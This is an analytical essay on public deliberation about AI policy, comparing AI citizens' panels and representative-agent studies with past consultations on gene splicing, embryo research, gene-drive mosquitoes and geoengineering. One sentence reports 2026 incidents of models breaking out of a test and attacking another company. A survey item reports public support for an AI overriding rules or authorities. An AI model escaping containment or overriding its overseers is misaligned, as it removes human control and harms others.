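A deliberative poll ends with a confidential questionnaire instead of a vote. Members don't have to agree on anything, so they feel less pressure to go along with the group. Ideally, a control group answers the same questions before and after the event without deliberating.

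### What sixty Belgians wanted

The Belgian members wanted Europe to invest more in its own AI, make decisions faster and take the lead on global agreements. They worried that such agreements might slow European developers while other powers carried on. Their introduction quotes a member's poem that accepts that a world without AI is gone.

Some of their proposals were quite strict. They wanted the EU to treat deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as high risk and to fine suppliers whose systems failed an assessment of their costs and benefits to society. They also wanted Europe to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems after misuse or a breach of its rules. This power would allow a forced shutdown of the narrow kind, and it resembles one the European Commission already has over general-purpose models.

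The members approved every message almost unanimously. The organisers published the main objections, none of which was a call for a halt. Two members even thought the message on the environment was too hard on AI. One said that making polluters pay would mainly punish research and development, and the other asked why AI should pay for its energy use when other programs didn't.

However, a panel of 60 would contain few supporters of a halt to start with. If one Belgian in ten wanted AI stopped, and those people accepted the invitation half as often as everyone else, about three would have been on the panel. They would have had to persuade nearly all the other members to call for a halt in the messages.

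The organisers also measured how the members' attitudes changed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Attitude | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |

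These changes are large and in the direction the inclusion claim predicts. But the organisers don't mention a control group, and the members may have wanted to please their hosts after three friendly weekends. The drop in concern about employment is also hard to reconcile with the panel's text, in which it warns of lost pay, rising unemployment and threats to many professions.

The members' trust in AI rose much more than their trust in the governments that regulate it. There is almost no sign here that inclusion increased trust in public institutions, which is how some of its supporters expect it to work.

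The members could have called for a halt, but the organisers did little to invite it. They asked for the panel's view on the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe, and suggested that members discuss how AI might develop rather than what the EU should or shouldn't do. They also left out technical explanations of how AI works. The members chose themes including health, work, education and defence, but not the loss of control over advanced models, one of the main reasons people give for wanting a moratorium.

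The panel also came too late to shape the EU's AI Act. Negotiations had recently finished, so the members could only comment on the law. Press Club Brussels noted a gap between the Act and the members' concerns, especially about deepfakes and the environment. Belgian and EU officials gave feedback at a closing event, but there is no sign that they had promised to act on any of the messages. The members wrote that they had done their part and now expected decision-makers to do theirs.

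### Who asks the question

Belgium's government commissioned its own panel, but technology companies have helped organize some of the largest deliberations on AI. *Navigating the Future of AI*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, describes a forum on chatbots that Meta held with Stanford researchers. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), Meta and five other companies joined Stanford for a later forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

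Universities organised two more deliberations. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an American deliberative poll. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, covers an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland.

| Deliberation | Members | Subject | Could members ask for a halt? | Organiser |
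|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, early 2024 | 60 | The development of AI in Europe | Yes, but nobody suggested it | Belgian foreign ministry |
| Meta's chatbot forum, reported 2024 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should develop and deal with people | They could reject particular uses | Meta and Stanford |
| US national deliberation, October 2025 | 202, plus 52 from Colorado | Rules for algorithms that make decisions about people | Not to frontier AI, which was outside the subject | Stanford |
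| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | How to use AI agents, and where they are most valuable | Not in the guiding questions | Stanford, Meta and five other companies |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | Attitudes towards AI | Probably, since citizens wrote the proposals | EPFL, with the University of Geneva |

According to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, participants in the forum on AI agents favoured low-risk uses and accepted high-stakes ones if there were safeguards. The companies can use that result when they design products. But it is little evidence of whether participants would support a moratorium, because someone who thinks nobody should build such agents can't express that view by ranking their uses.

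The Swiss assembly is a better test because its 40 members wrote their own proposals. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that they agreed on 20 proposals to regulate and support the use of AI. The organiser was a university centre for AI, which might have influenced the choice of speakers or the tone. But the members were aware of the risks, and their main worries included cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

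The American poll had control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, so researchers could separate the effect of deliberating from other changes in opinion. Its proposals came from a Colorado law on AI used in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. Rose reports that Colorado has since repealed and replaced that law, which shows how quickly a consultation on a specific text can become outdated.

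Britain held a People's Panel on AI in November 2023. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, found that many of the Belgian panel's messages matched the British panel's findings. Davies works for the organisation that ran the British panel, and similar organisers may ask similar questions, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

No government or company appears to have promised to carry out these groups' recommendations. The groups belong with consultation or placation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Rose, who worked on Meta's programme, says organisations treated many of the early efforts as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their main decisions.

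All five also took place before the protests and security incidents of 2026. A panel that met today would hear about models that broke out of a test and attacked another company. Its members might still prefer safeguards to a halt, but we can't infer that from a panel held in 2024.

### Does deliberation make people more moderate?

The best controlled evidence comes from a deliberative poll on subjects other than AI. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. In groups of about 13, they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and they questioned experts who disagreed. The participants and a control group of 844 rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event.

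Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals. On 20 of these, they either came significantly closer together than the control group did or ended up on the same side. Many gave up strict positions. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%.

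Even participants who had chosen 0 or 10 became less extreme, and they moved significantly more than the control group on all 26 proposals. The comparison matters because anyone who starts at 0 or 10 can only stay there or become less extreme, whether or not they deliberate.

The parties moved closer together, but not always towards the middle. Republicans turned against forced returns, and Democrats' opposition also grew, from 63% to 78%. If AI policy worked the same way, deliberation could strengthen a majority for a pause as easily as weaken it.

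One of the proposals, which would have required zero carbon emissions from cars, trucks and buses, resembles a technology ban. After deliberating, Democrats lowered their rating of it from 6.9 to 6.1, while Republicans stayed at about 3. Democrats also became less favourable to expanding oil and gas production, so they had not become friendlier to the industry. This combination is roughly what advocates of inclusion hope for with AI. But it is only one proposal, and most Democrats who take part in politics had heard arguments about it for years.

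Fishkin and colleagues think that partisans changed their views because they had rarely heard the other side's arguments. This may apply less to AI, because the Sanders and Casar bill had similar support in both parties. Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that hadn't strongly divided them, so we shouldn't expect a debate about frontier models to produce the large changes seen on immigration.

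A government that published the briefing but skipped the discussions shouldn't expect the same effect. Earlier deliberative polls that tested each part of the process separately found little change among people who only received information.

Most of the changes in policy views didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each participant's views on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 about ten months later. When participants were compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear.

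The researchers reply that this doesn't matter much for a consultation, which aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That's a good defence of using a mini-public to advise a legislature. It doesn't support the hope that deliberation will calm the public, because the participants drift back towards their old views and everyone else didn't take part.

Some effects on behaviour did last. A year later, participants differed from the control group in how they voted and planned to vote, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement. Former members of an AI panel might therefore be more active in politics but hold much the same views as before. Inclusion could make those who started out wanting a halt better campaigners.

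Researchers could test the inclusion claim more directly with a deliberative poll on frontier AI whose proposals included a moratorium, licensing and no new rules. Supporters of each proposal would help write the briefing. If support for the moratorium fell among participants but not in the control group, that would be much better evidence than the results of a panel that never discussed a moratorium.

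### Public input to a model's rules

Some companies have asked the public to help write rules for an AI model rather than help write a law. Anthropic uses a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the model's training. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, on an early experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that they asked 1,000 people to help draft such principles. The research paper on the experiment appeared in 2024.

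Asking the public to propose principles for a chatbot gives people unusually direct influence over a technology, since researchers can turn a sentence that participants agree on into training material. It also assumes that the company will build the model. A participant could propose that the chatbot should admit uncertainty, but "don't train this model" makes no sense as a principle for the model to follow. The company also decides which of its models, if any, will use the principles.

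The Collective Intelligence Project now runs international consultations called Global Dialogues. In its *Democracy and AI*, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, and 28% agreed that an AI system should override rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Both figures may be too high, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Still, a public with views like these would be unlikely to demand a complete ban, and might accept more AI in government than safety advocates would like. The organisation says the British and American AI safety institutes were among those that used the findings, partly to decide what to evaluate.

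AI can also help run deliberations. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn points of agreement from large online discussions into draft policy clauses, which experts and the public then revised before a final vote. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* describes a newer platform in Washington, D.C., where an AI moderator writes a statement of consensus and the questions for the next round.

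Konya and colleagues ranked ideas by how much support they drew across different groups. Under this method, a halt that only one camp wanted would probably rank lower, but a pause that most voters in both parties supported might rank near the top if that support lasted through the discussion.

### Can an AI agent stand in for a person?

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested AI agents that take part in a discussion on a person's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, argue that such agents could represent people in far more discussions than they have time for, including discussions that are technical or involve confidential information.

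Their study of real people had 746 American participants. Each tried three processes in random order, each time dividing a budget among four priorities for AI safety policy:

- In the direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- In the agent process, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then joined the debate in the participant's place.
- In the single-AI process, one AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

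Participants rated the direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, the agent process 6.9 and the single AI 6.1, so the agents closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap on a more detailed satisfaction questionnaire. Participants rated the agent process about as fair as taking part directly.

No participant debated with another person, so the study can't show whether agents are a good substitute for a citizens' panel. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to choose between an agent and a discussion with other people.

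When the researchers asked, participants generally agreed that their agent had conveyed their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said, though one felt that the agent "was steamrolled". But even if an agent conveys someone's opinions accurately, it may stick to her interview and defend a view that she would have given up after hearing a new argument. People who debated directly changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 for those represented by agents.

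A separate experiment with nearly 6,000 simulated discussions measured how much influence each agent had. If a represented person wants shares $p_1$ to $p_4$ of the budget and the group settles on $g_1$ to $g_4$, the similarity is

$$S = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - g_i|$$

Someone who wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 for four priorities but gets 25 for each is off by 15, 5, 5 and 15, a total of 40. The similarity is 100 minus half that total, or 80. Agents pulled the result closer to what the person they represented wanted when they spoke later or were told to write at length, cooperate less or name exact numbers. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence. In a real consultation, people who knew these tricks or had a better model could get more than their fair share, and 80% of the participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

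The format also gave participants no way to vote to stop AI development, or even to spend less, because they had to spend 100% of a budget on the four priorities. Anthis and colleagues had first let agents write policy freely, but the agents agreed with each other at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore switched to a budget, where more money for one priority means less for another.

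The deeper objection concerns consent. An agent might correctly predict that a woman would accept the release of a new model if outside experts had tested it, but she still hasn't accepted anything. If the tests miss a danger and she is harmed, the company can't fairly tell her that she agreed. Someone who sits through an interview has let an agent speak for her in one discussion, but she hasn't agreed to whatever the agents decide. Residents who felt that officials had only wanted their approval would probably feel worse about a process they hadn't attended at all.

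Anthis and colleagues accept part of this, and say that agents should amplify human input, not replace it. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *AI-Voyager*, saying that perspectives invented by a model cannot represent the communities they name. Their system helps people read AI bills and draft changes. It can explain a bill from the viewpoint of, say, a developer or a civilian, but they don't claim that it represents either group.

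In one study, 24 people who knew little about two AI bills explored them with a question-answering system and then said what they would change. They mostly asked practical questions about what the bills covered, how the licensing would work and who would enforce them. The system's answers linked to the exact passages in the bills, but participants rarely opened the links.

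## What happened when outsiders were consulted early on a new technology?

Early consultation has been followed by permissive laws in some cases and by sudden halts in others. Britain consulted a mixed committee about embryo research in 1982 and still allows the research. In 2025, Burkina Faso shut down a malaria project that had spent years winning over the villages where it worked. A fairer test of consultation would choose cases by who took part and when, and only then look at how they ended, because someone who starts from a famous ban and looks for a missing consultation will probably find one. The mini-publics on AI can't provide that test yet, because no government appears to have promised to act on their advice.

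### Gene splicing in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on two types of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One type would have given bacteria resistance genes of a kind they didn't already have. The other would have joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The pause was voluntary and applied only to those experiments.

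Outsiders had little part in what came next. The 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California brought together scientists, with some journalists and lawyers, to discuss how, not whether, the research should proceed. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes an open letter to the participants in which the Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, demanded public participation. The chapter had no representative at the meeting. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, then wrote safety guidelines with a committee of mainly biomedical researchers. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 (the most secure).

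Cambridge, Massachusetts, found out late that Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Harvard announced a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper, but the notice said only that the university would "renovate" some space and didn't mention recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, another newspaper ran a cover story, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

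Accounts differ on which research this moratorium covered. Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People says it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The narrower account is probably right, because the city then set up a board to review P3 research specifically.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter to the council how he chose the members (City of Cambridge (1976)). He had rejected a mix of supporters and opponents, who he thought would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members, and a panel of scientists, because most had fixed views. Instead he picked residents, including a public health nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor. Even so, one of the board's nine members, Sheldon Krimsky, was a partisan aligned with Science for the People. The board met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides,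 according to *A Controversy On Tape*. It could hire consultants and request documents from the universities, but its only formal power was to advise the health commissioner.

The board recommended letting the research continue with extra safeguards. The council put these recommendations into the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which passed 9 to 0 in February. P3 experiments had to use organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and institutions had to try to detect those organisms in their workers. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiments, and the city could fine violators $200 a day or close the facility. The Harvard Crimson reported that Vellucci, who had fought for a complete ban, also voted for the ordinance.

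This was a success for public engagement, as it is often described, but it doesn't fit the inclusion claim neatly. Residents got seats on the board after a moratorium had started, and probably because of it, since Harvard and MIT had good reason to cooperate with the board while their experiments were on hold. The board did replace the moratorium with rules, but a council that split 5 to 4 over a three-month pause might never have passed a permanent ban even without the board.

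Many scientists in Cambridge saw the ordinance as a defeat. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city prohibited work that the NIH allowed. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space, in some cases as far away as New York, until the university finished its laboratory.

### Why biotechnology firms came to accept the rules

Scheffler's most useful evidence comes from a few years later, when companies arrived and met different rules in neighbouring cities. Somerville had no ordinance, because it had no university laboratories doing this work. When a firm called the Genetics Institute planned a laboratory there, about 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981. An alderman asked how Somerville should feel about something that had frightened scientists themselves five years earlier. The city seemed ready to consider a ban, and the company gave up on the site.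 It next tried Boston, where hundreds of residents attended hearings before the city settled on rules like Cambridge's. In 1982, the company moved to Cambridge.

Biogen, another early company, had chosen Cambridge in 1980 even though one of its investors warned about the regulations. An executive reasoned that Cambridge had already had its fight, while the surrounding cities were still unpredictable. Biogen even helped revive the ordinance after the city repealed it by accident. The company accepted inspections and fees but wanted the city to decide on its permit only once, because under a yearly review the city could have closed an expensive plant.

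In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating to build a much larger plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president then took water samples from the sewers. Biogen still got its plant, and no residents came to the hearings to oppose it, though the incident could have ended the project if trust is as fragile as Slovic's work suggests.

The earlier consultation may have helped, but Biogen also insisted that the bacteria weren't dangerous, and by then the city badly wanted jobs and taxes. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at a public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge.

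Biogen's scientists also wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, so the rules weren't the only attraction. In California, Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared more public demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus put its laboratories outside Berkeley for a similar reason. Both started without a citizens' board. At the time, the New York Times credited California's looser local rules with the industry's rapid growth there. Settled rules seem to have helped companies in places where people were already worried, but the technology could also advance where few people were consulted.

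### Embryo research in Britain and Germany

Britain consulted outsiders before it had a law on embryo research. In 1978 the first baby was born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Four years later the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, and it invited evidence from organisations and the public.

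The committee's 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos under licence, for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. People disagreed about whether this made a moral difference, but the limit was easy to enforce because it was a fixed number of days. Three members dissented and opposed all embryo research.

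Even after the report, MPs voted 238 to 66 in February 1985 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. Opponents stopped it only by using up the time available for debate. A researcher judging the results at that point would have concluded that early inclusion did nothing to prevent a ban, or even encouraged one.

Over the next five years, scientists and patients' groups lobbied MPs. Two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that included lay people and applied the 14-day limit before any law required it. In April 1990, doctors in London reported pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease. Days later, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 put the limit into law and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority.

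The Warnock Committee gave MPs a workable alternative to a ban, which advocates of inclusion say outsiders can help produce. It's hard to say how many votes that changed, because the lobbying and the medical results came between the report and the vote.

The German government also set up an early committee, in 1984, made up of scientists, doctors, lawyers, philosophers and theologians and led by Ernst Benda, a former president of the Constitutional Court. Its report would have allowed some research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 was stricter and made it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose other than its own survival.

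Both countries used a committee, so something else must explain why they ended up so far apart. Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and in 1975 its Constitutional Court had ruled that the state must protect unborn life, so German legislators had less freedom than British ones. Nazi medical crimes had also made many Germans wary of letting researchers decide which lives to protect. Opposition to the research was broader in Germany too, and included many Greens and feminists as well as churches and conservatives.

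### Mitochondrial donation

Britain consulted more widely on its next big decision in this field. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause severe illness. Doctors can avoid this by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, but British law did not allow them to start a pregnancy with such an embryo.

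In 2012 the UK's fertility regulator consulted the public on mitochondrial donation through deliberative workshops, a representative survey, open meetings, a patient focus group and an online questionnaire. It told ministers the next year that there was general support for the treatment if it was safe enough and clinics offered it under strict regulation. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the new rules by 382 to 128, and they took effect that October. Doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight children had been born after the treatment.

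Most people who responded to the health department's separate consultation on the draft rules in 2014 opposed them. Respondents had chosen to take part, and opponents had organised. If ministers had relied on the number of responses on each side, they might have concluded that the public wanted to keep the ban. The American comments on open AI models seem to have leaned the other way, so written comments can mislead in either direction, depending on who is more motivated to write.

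The consultation probably made it easier for MPs to vote yes, but the issue was also unusually clear. The treatment was for a small number of families, and several mothers had publicly described losing children to the disease. Britain also had a regulator with more than twenty years of experience, so Parliament could allow the treatment and still let the regulator decide whether to license it in each case.

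### A malaria project in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research group funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, wants to reduce the number of mosquitoes that spread malaria. It plans to use a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to almost all of an animal's offspring and so spreads through a wild population. Its team in Burkina Faso had been working since 2012 and planned to start with modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive.

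A mosquito release affects everyone in a village, including people who don't want it, so asking each person for consent doesn't really solve the problem. The project instead sought acceptance from whole communities, an approach described in *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit*, and it put on plays in local languages and made radio programmes. This was hard to do, and Scientific American's *A Revolutionary Genetic Experiment is Planned for a West African Village* reports that the residents of one village had no word for "gene".

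In July 2019 the team released sterile male mosquitoes in Bana, a village of about 759 people. The project had a permit from the national biosafety agency, and its engagement programme had established community acceptance, according to *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal*. Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked for the project, also describe significant engagement before the release in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*. Moloo (2018) had argued that it was far from clear that the villages had given free, prior and informed consent.

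In July 2025 the project got further approvals from the biosafety agency, the environmental agency, an ethics committee and the affected villages to release mosquitoes that produce mostly male offspring, according to Target Malaria (2025). On 11 August the team released about 16,000 of them in the village of Souroukoudingan.

A week later, police raided the researchers' institute. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, cites minutes of a meeting at which the researchers complained that officers had searched everyone in case they had mosquitoes in their pockets. On 22 August the research ministry ended all the project's activities in the country. The same ministry oversees the biosafety agency that had issued the permit six weeks earlier. The institute killed its remaining mosquitoes, and the government sprayed the village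 with insecticide.

News Ghana's *Building trust, talent and technology to defeat malaria* (2025), published on 20 August for World Mosquito Day, quotes the project's head of engagement in Burkina Faso calling its approach a blueprint for responsible research in Africa. She presumably said this before the raid. Her description may have been fair, since there is no sign that the villages withdrew their consent.

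UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* (2026) reports that the government cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty as its reasons for the halt. T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) attributes the halt to a disinformation campaign coordinated by Russia, along with anti-Western feeling and local activists. Disinformation could help explain the sudden reversal, but not all of the opposition was invented abroad. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had objected openly to the release, and its representative, Ali Tapsoba, wants a moratorium because he thinks that having fewer mosquitoes could harm the environment in unpredictable ways.

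The army had also seized power in 2022. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes Target Malaria as the latest of several non-governmental organisations to come under pressure from the military rulers. The project had done much of its work to win support under earlier governments, and a village's agreement couldn't protect the project from a new government that distrusted foreign money.

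Some developers think so much discussion is part of the problem. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, argue that long debates about risk and global regulation have stalled field trials because participants confuse a small trial with large-scale use. They want national authorities to regulate confined trials. However, the government stopped Target Malaria's small release even though national authorities had issued permits for it.

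### Harvard's balloon and the Sámi

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the stratosphere. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2019 the university set up an outside committee to oversee the project, and the researchers promised not to fly the balloon without the committee's approval.

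The team wanted to test the balloon's equipment in June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, without carrying any particles. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, said the team chose Sweden because an American operator had cancelled and the Swedish Space Corporation was available and experienced. Kiruna is in the homeland of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. Oksanen (2023) found in *Dimming the midnight sun?* that the Sámi learned of the flight from campaigners against geoengineering.

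In February 2021 the Saami Council and three environmental groups wrote to the committee. In *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), they complained that the project had agreed to fly without, as far as they knew, talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Sámi. They also objected that almost all the members of the committee Harvard had appointed were American. The committee recommended suspending equipment flights until it had consulted people in Sweden, and the researchers supported this. Neither the flight nor the consultation took place. The team had suspended work by August 2023, and Shaw and Stock announced the project's end in March 2024 in *An Update on SCoPEx*.

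Oksanen blames the failure to consult, and he may be right that it turned the Sámi into active opponents and pushed them closer to environmental groups. But the letter also said there was no acceptable reason for the project to take place in Sweden or anywhere else, and that research should wait for a global consensus. A better-organised consultation would probably not have changed that view, and if Harvard had asked in 2019, the Sámi might just have said no sooner. Oksanen notes that Indigenous peoples have learned to refuse early when in doubt, because projects become harder to stop once developers have spent money on them.

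Part of the dispute was over how broadly to judge one small experiment. The researchers argued that no single project should have to settle whether solar geoengineering is ethical or could ever be governed. SilverLining, an organisation that also commented on the project's oversight, went further and said that public engagement shouldn't directly influence decisions about small scientific experiments. These are fair points about a balloon carrying no particles. But the opponents cared about where the research might lead, and without another place to discuss that, they can only try to stop the next experiment.

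Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its work, draws a different lesson in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. She says the committee arrived years after the project began and looked like an afterthought. She worries that researchers will become more secretive, and quotes one of the project's leaders as saying they wouldn't be as open next time.

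The researchers gave up SCoPEx, though no government had banned it. By then David Keith, one of the two professors who started it, had left Harvard. We can't tell whether the project would have survived without the Sámi objections.

### Tests in Mexico, California and Australia

In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons from Baja California Sur in Mexico without consulting anyone. It had no permission from the government and didn't warn nearby communities, according to Mexico News Daily. The two-person company had planned to sell "cooling credits", but it didn't track or recover the balloons, so it couldn't say what they had done.

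The Government of Mexico's *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023) followed in January. If the inclusion claim is right, a developer who ignores everyone should provoke this kind of restriction, which covers careful experiments as well as careless ones. But the announcement was a press release, not a statute. When C2G, a group working on the governance of climate technologies, asked the Mexican official Agustín Ávila what had led to it, he began by saying that the climate crisis needed real solutions. The government may have disliked the technology as well as the company's behaviour.

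In Alameda, California, elected officials stopped researchers from spraying salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. Bedsworth thinks this happened partly because there was no genuine public process. In Australia, researchers tested cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of the local Manduburra people, who sent an observer. Oksanen treats this as evidence that asking first works. That's plausible, but the test might also have been easier to accept because it was meant to protect a reef that people there already wanted to save.

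It can also be hard to tell whether a community has consented. In Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in Canada, one of two Haida councils approved an experiment in fertilising the ocean, but the other didn't, and many Haida people rejected the project.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | When outsiders took part | Their power | Who was missing | Visible benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing in Cambridge | During a moratorium | Advice that the council adopted | Residents, when scientists wrote the first rules | Little in 1977, jobs and taxes by 1982 | Allowed with safeguards |
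| Embryo research in Britain | Before the law | Advice to government | No obvious group | Fertility treatment and embryo testing | Allowed up to 14 days |
| Mitochondrial donation | Before clinical use | Advice to government | No obvious group | Healthy children for affected families | Allowed under licence |
| Embryo research in Germany | Before the law | Advice to government | No obvious group | Similar to Britain | Banned |
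| Target Malaria | Before the releases | Villages' agreement, but no control over the government | Disputed | None yet from the mosquitoes released | Terminated |
| SCoPEx | Committee from 2019, nobody in Sweden | The committee could withhold approval | The Sámi and the Swedish public | None yet | Abandoned |
| Make Sunsets in Mexico | Never | None | Everyone outside the company | None shown | Ban announced |

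Timing alone doesn't explain why some technologies went ahead and others stopped. Outsiders took part early in Germany and Burkina Faso but late in Cambridge. Outsiders' formal power doesn't explain much either, because most of the successful processes were only advisory.

It may matter more whether the people consulted had a connection to whoever could stop the project. The Cambridge board advised the city, which had imposed the moratorium, and the Warnock Committee reported to a government that could put the committee's ideas before Parliament. Target Malaria had the support of the villages and the regulators, but the military government could overrule both. SCoPEx consulted an American committee about a flight over Sweden. This explanation fits the cases partly because it was drawn from them, and Germany is still an exception.

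The results also match fairly well with how visible the benefits were. MPs could meet patients who wanted embryo research, whereas the mosquitoes released in Burkina Faso weren't expected to prevent any malaria themselves. Frontier AI is somewhere in between, because many people already find chatbots useful but may not see what they would lose if developers never built the next model.

A rough calculation shows how little weight these cases can bear. In six episodes, outsiders or their representatives took part before the main decision: embryo research in Britain and Germany, mitochondrial donation, the Great Barrier Reef test, and Target Malaria's releases in 2019 and 2025. Four of these went ahead without a halt. In four others they had no such part: Harvard's laboratory, SCoPEx, Make Sunsets and Alameda. All four ran into a halt, although Harvard's was temporary. If the four successes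 had been scattered at random among the ten episodes, the chance that all of them would fall in the consulted group is

$$\binom{6}{4} \Big/ \binom{10}{4} = \frac{15}{210} \approx 7\%.$$

The apparent support for inclusion weakens when the comparison includes Genentech and Cetus, as it should, since both went ahead without consulting a citizens' board. There are then six successes in twelve episodes, and the probability that at least four would fall in the consulted group by chance rises to 28%. Many more companies like them are probably missing from the comparison, because historians have little reason to write about a laboratory that opened quietly. The episodes also aren't independent, since two involve the same malaria project and two the same British system.

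Target Malaria's work in Uganda could provide a better comparison. The group is studying a similar strain there, with official approval, and hopes to test gene-drive mosquitoes somewhere in Africa by 2030. Its engagement methods are similar in both countries, but the governments are different. If researchers recorded the views of Ugandan villagers, opponents and officials now, they could later check whether those views predicted the outcome.

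## Why did some countries halt nuclear power or modified crops while others went on?

Public fear alone doesn't decide whether a government stops a technology. In the 1970s tens of thousands of people marched against nuclear power in both France and West Germany. France built nearly all the reactors its government wanted, while West German officials licensed no new ones for five years. By 2004 American farmers were growing genetically modified (GM) soya on most of their soya fields, but the European Union had approved no new GM crop for more than five years. Comparing countries that faced the same technology removes one difference that made embryo research, malaria mosquitoes and a Harvard balloon hard to compare. The results pose a problem for the inclusion claim, because some of the countries that let outsiders take part earliest rejected the technology.

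### Four countries and their reactors

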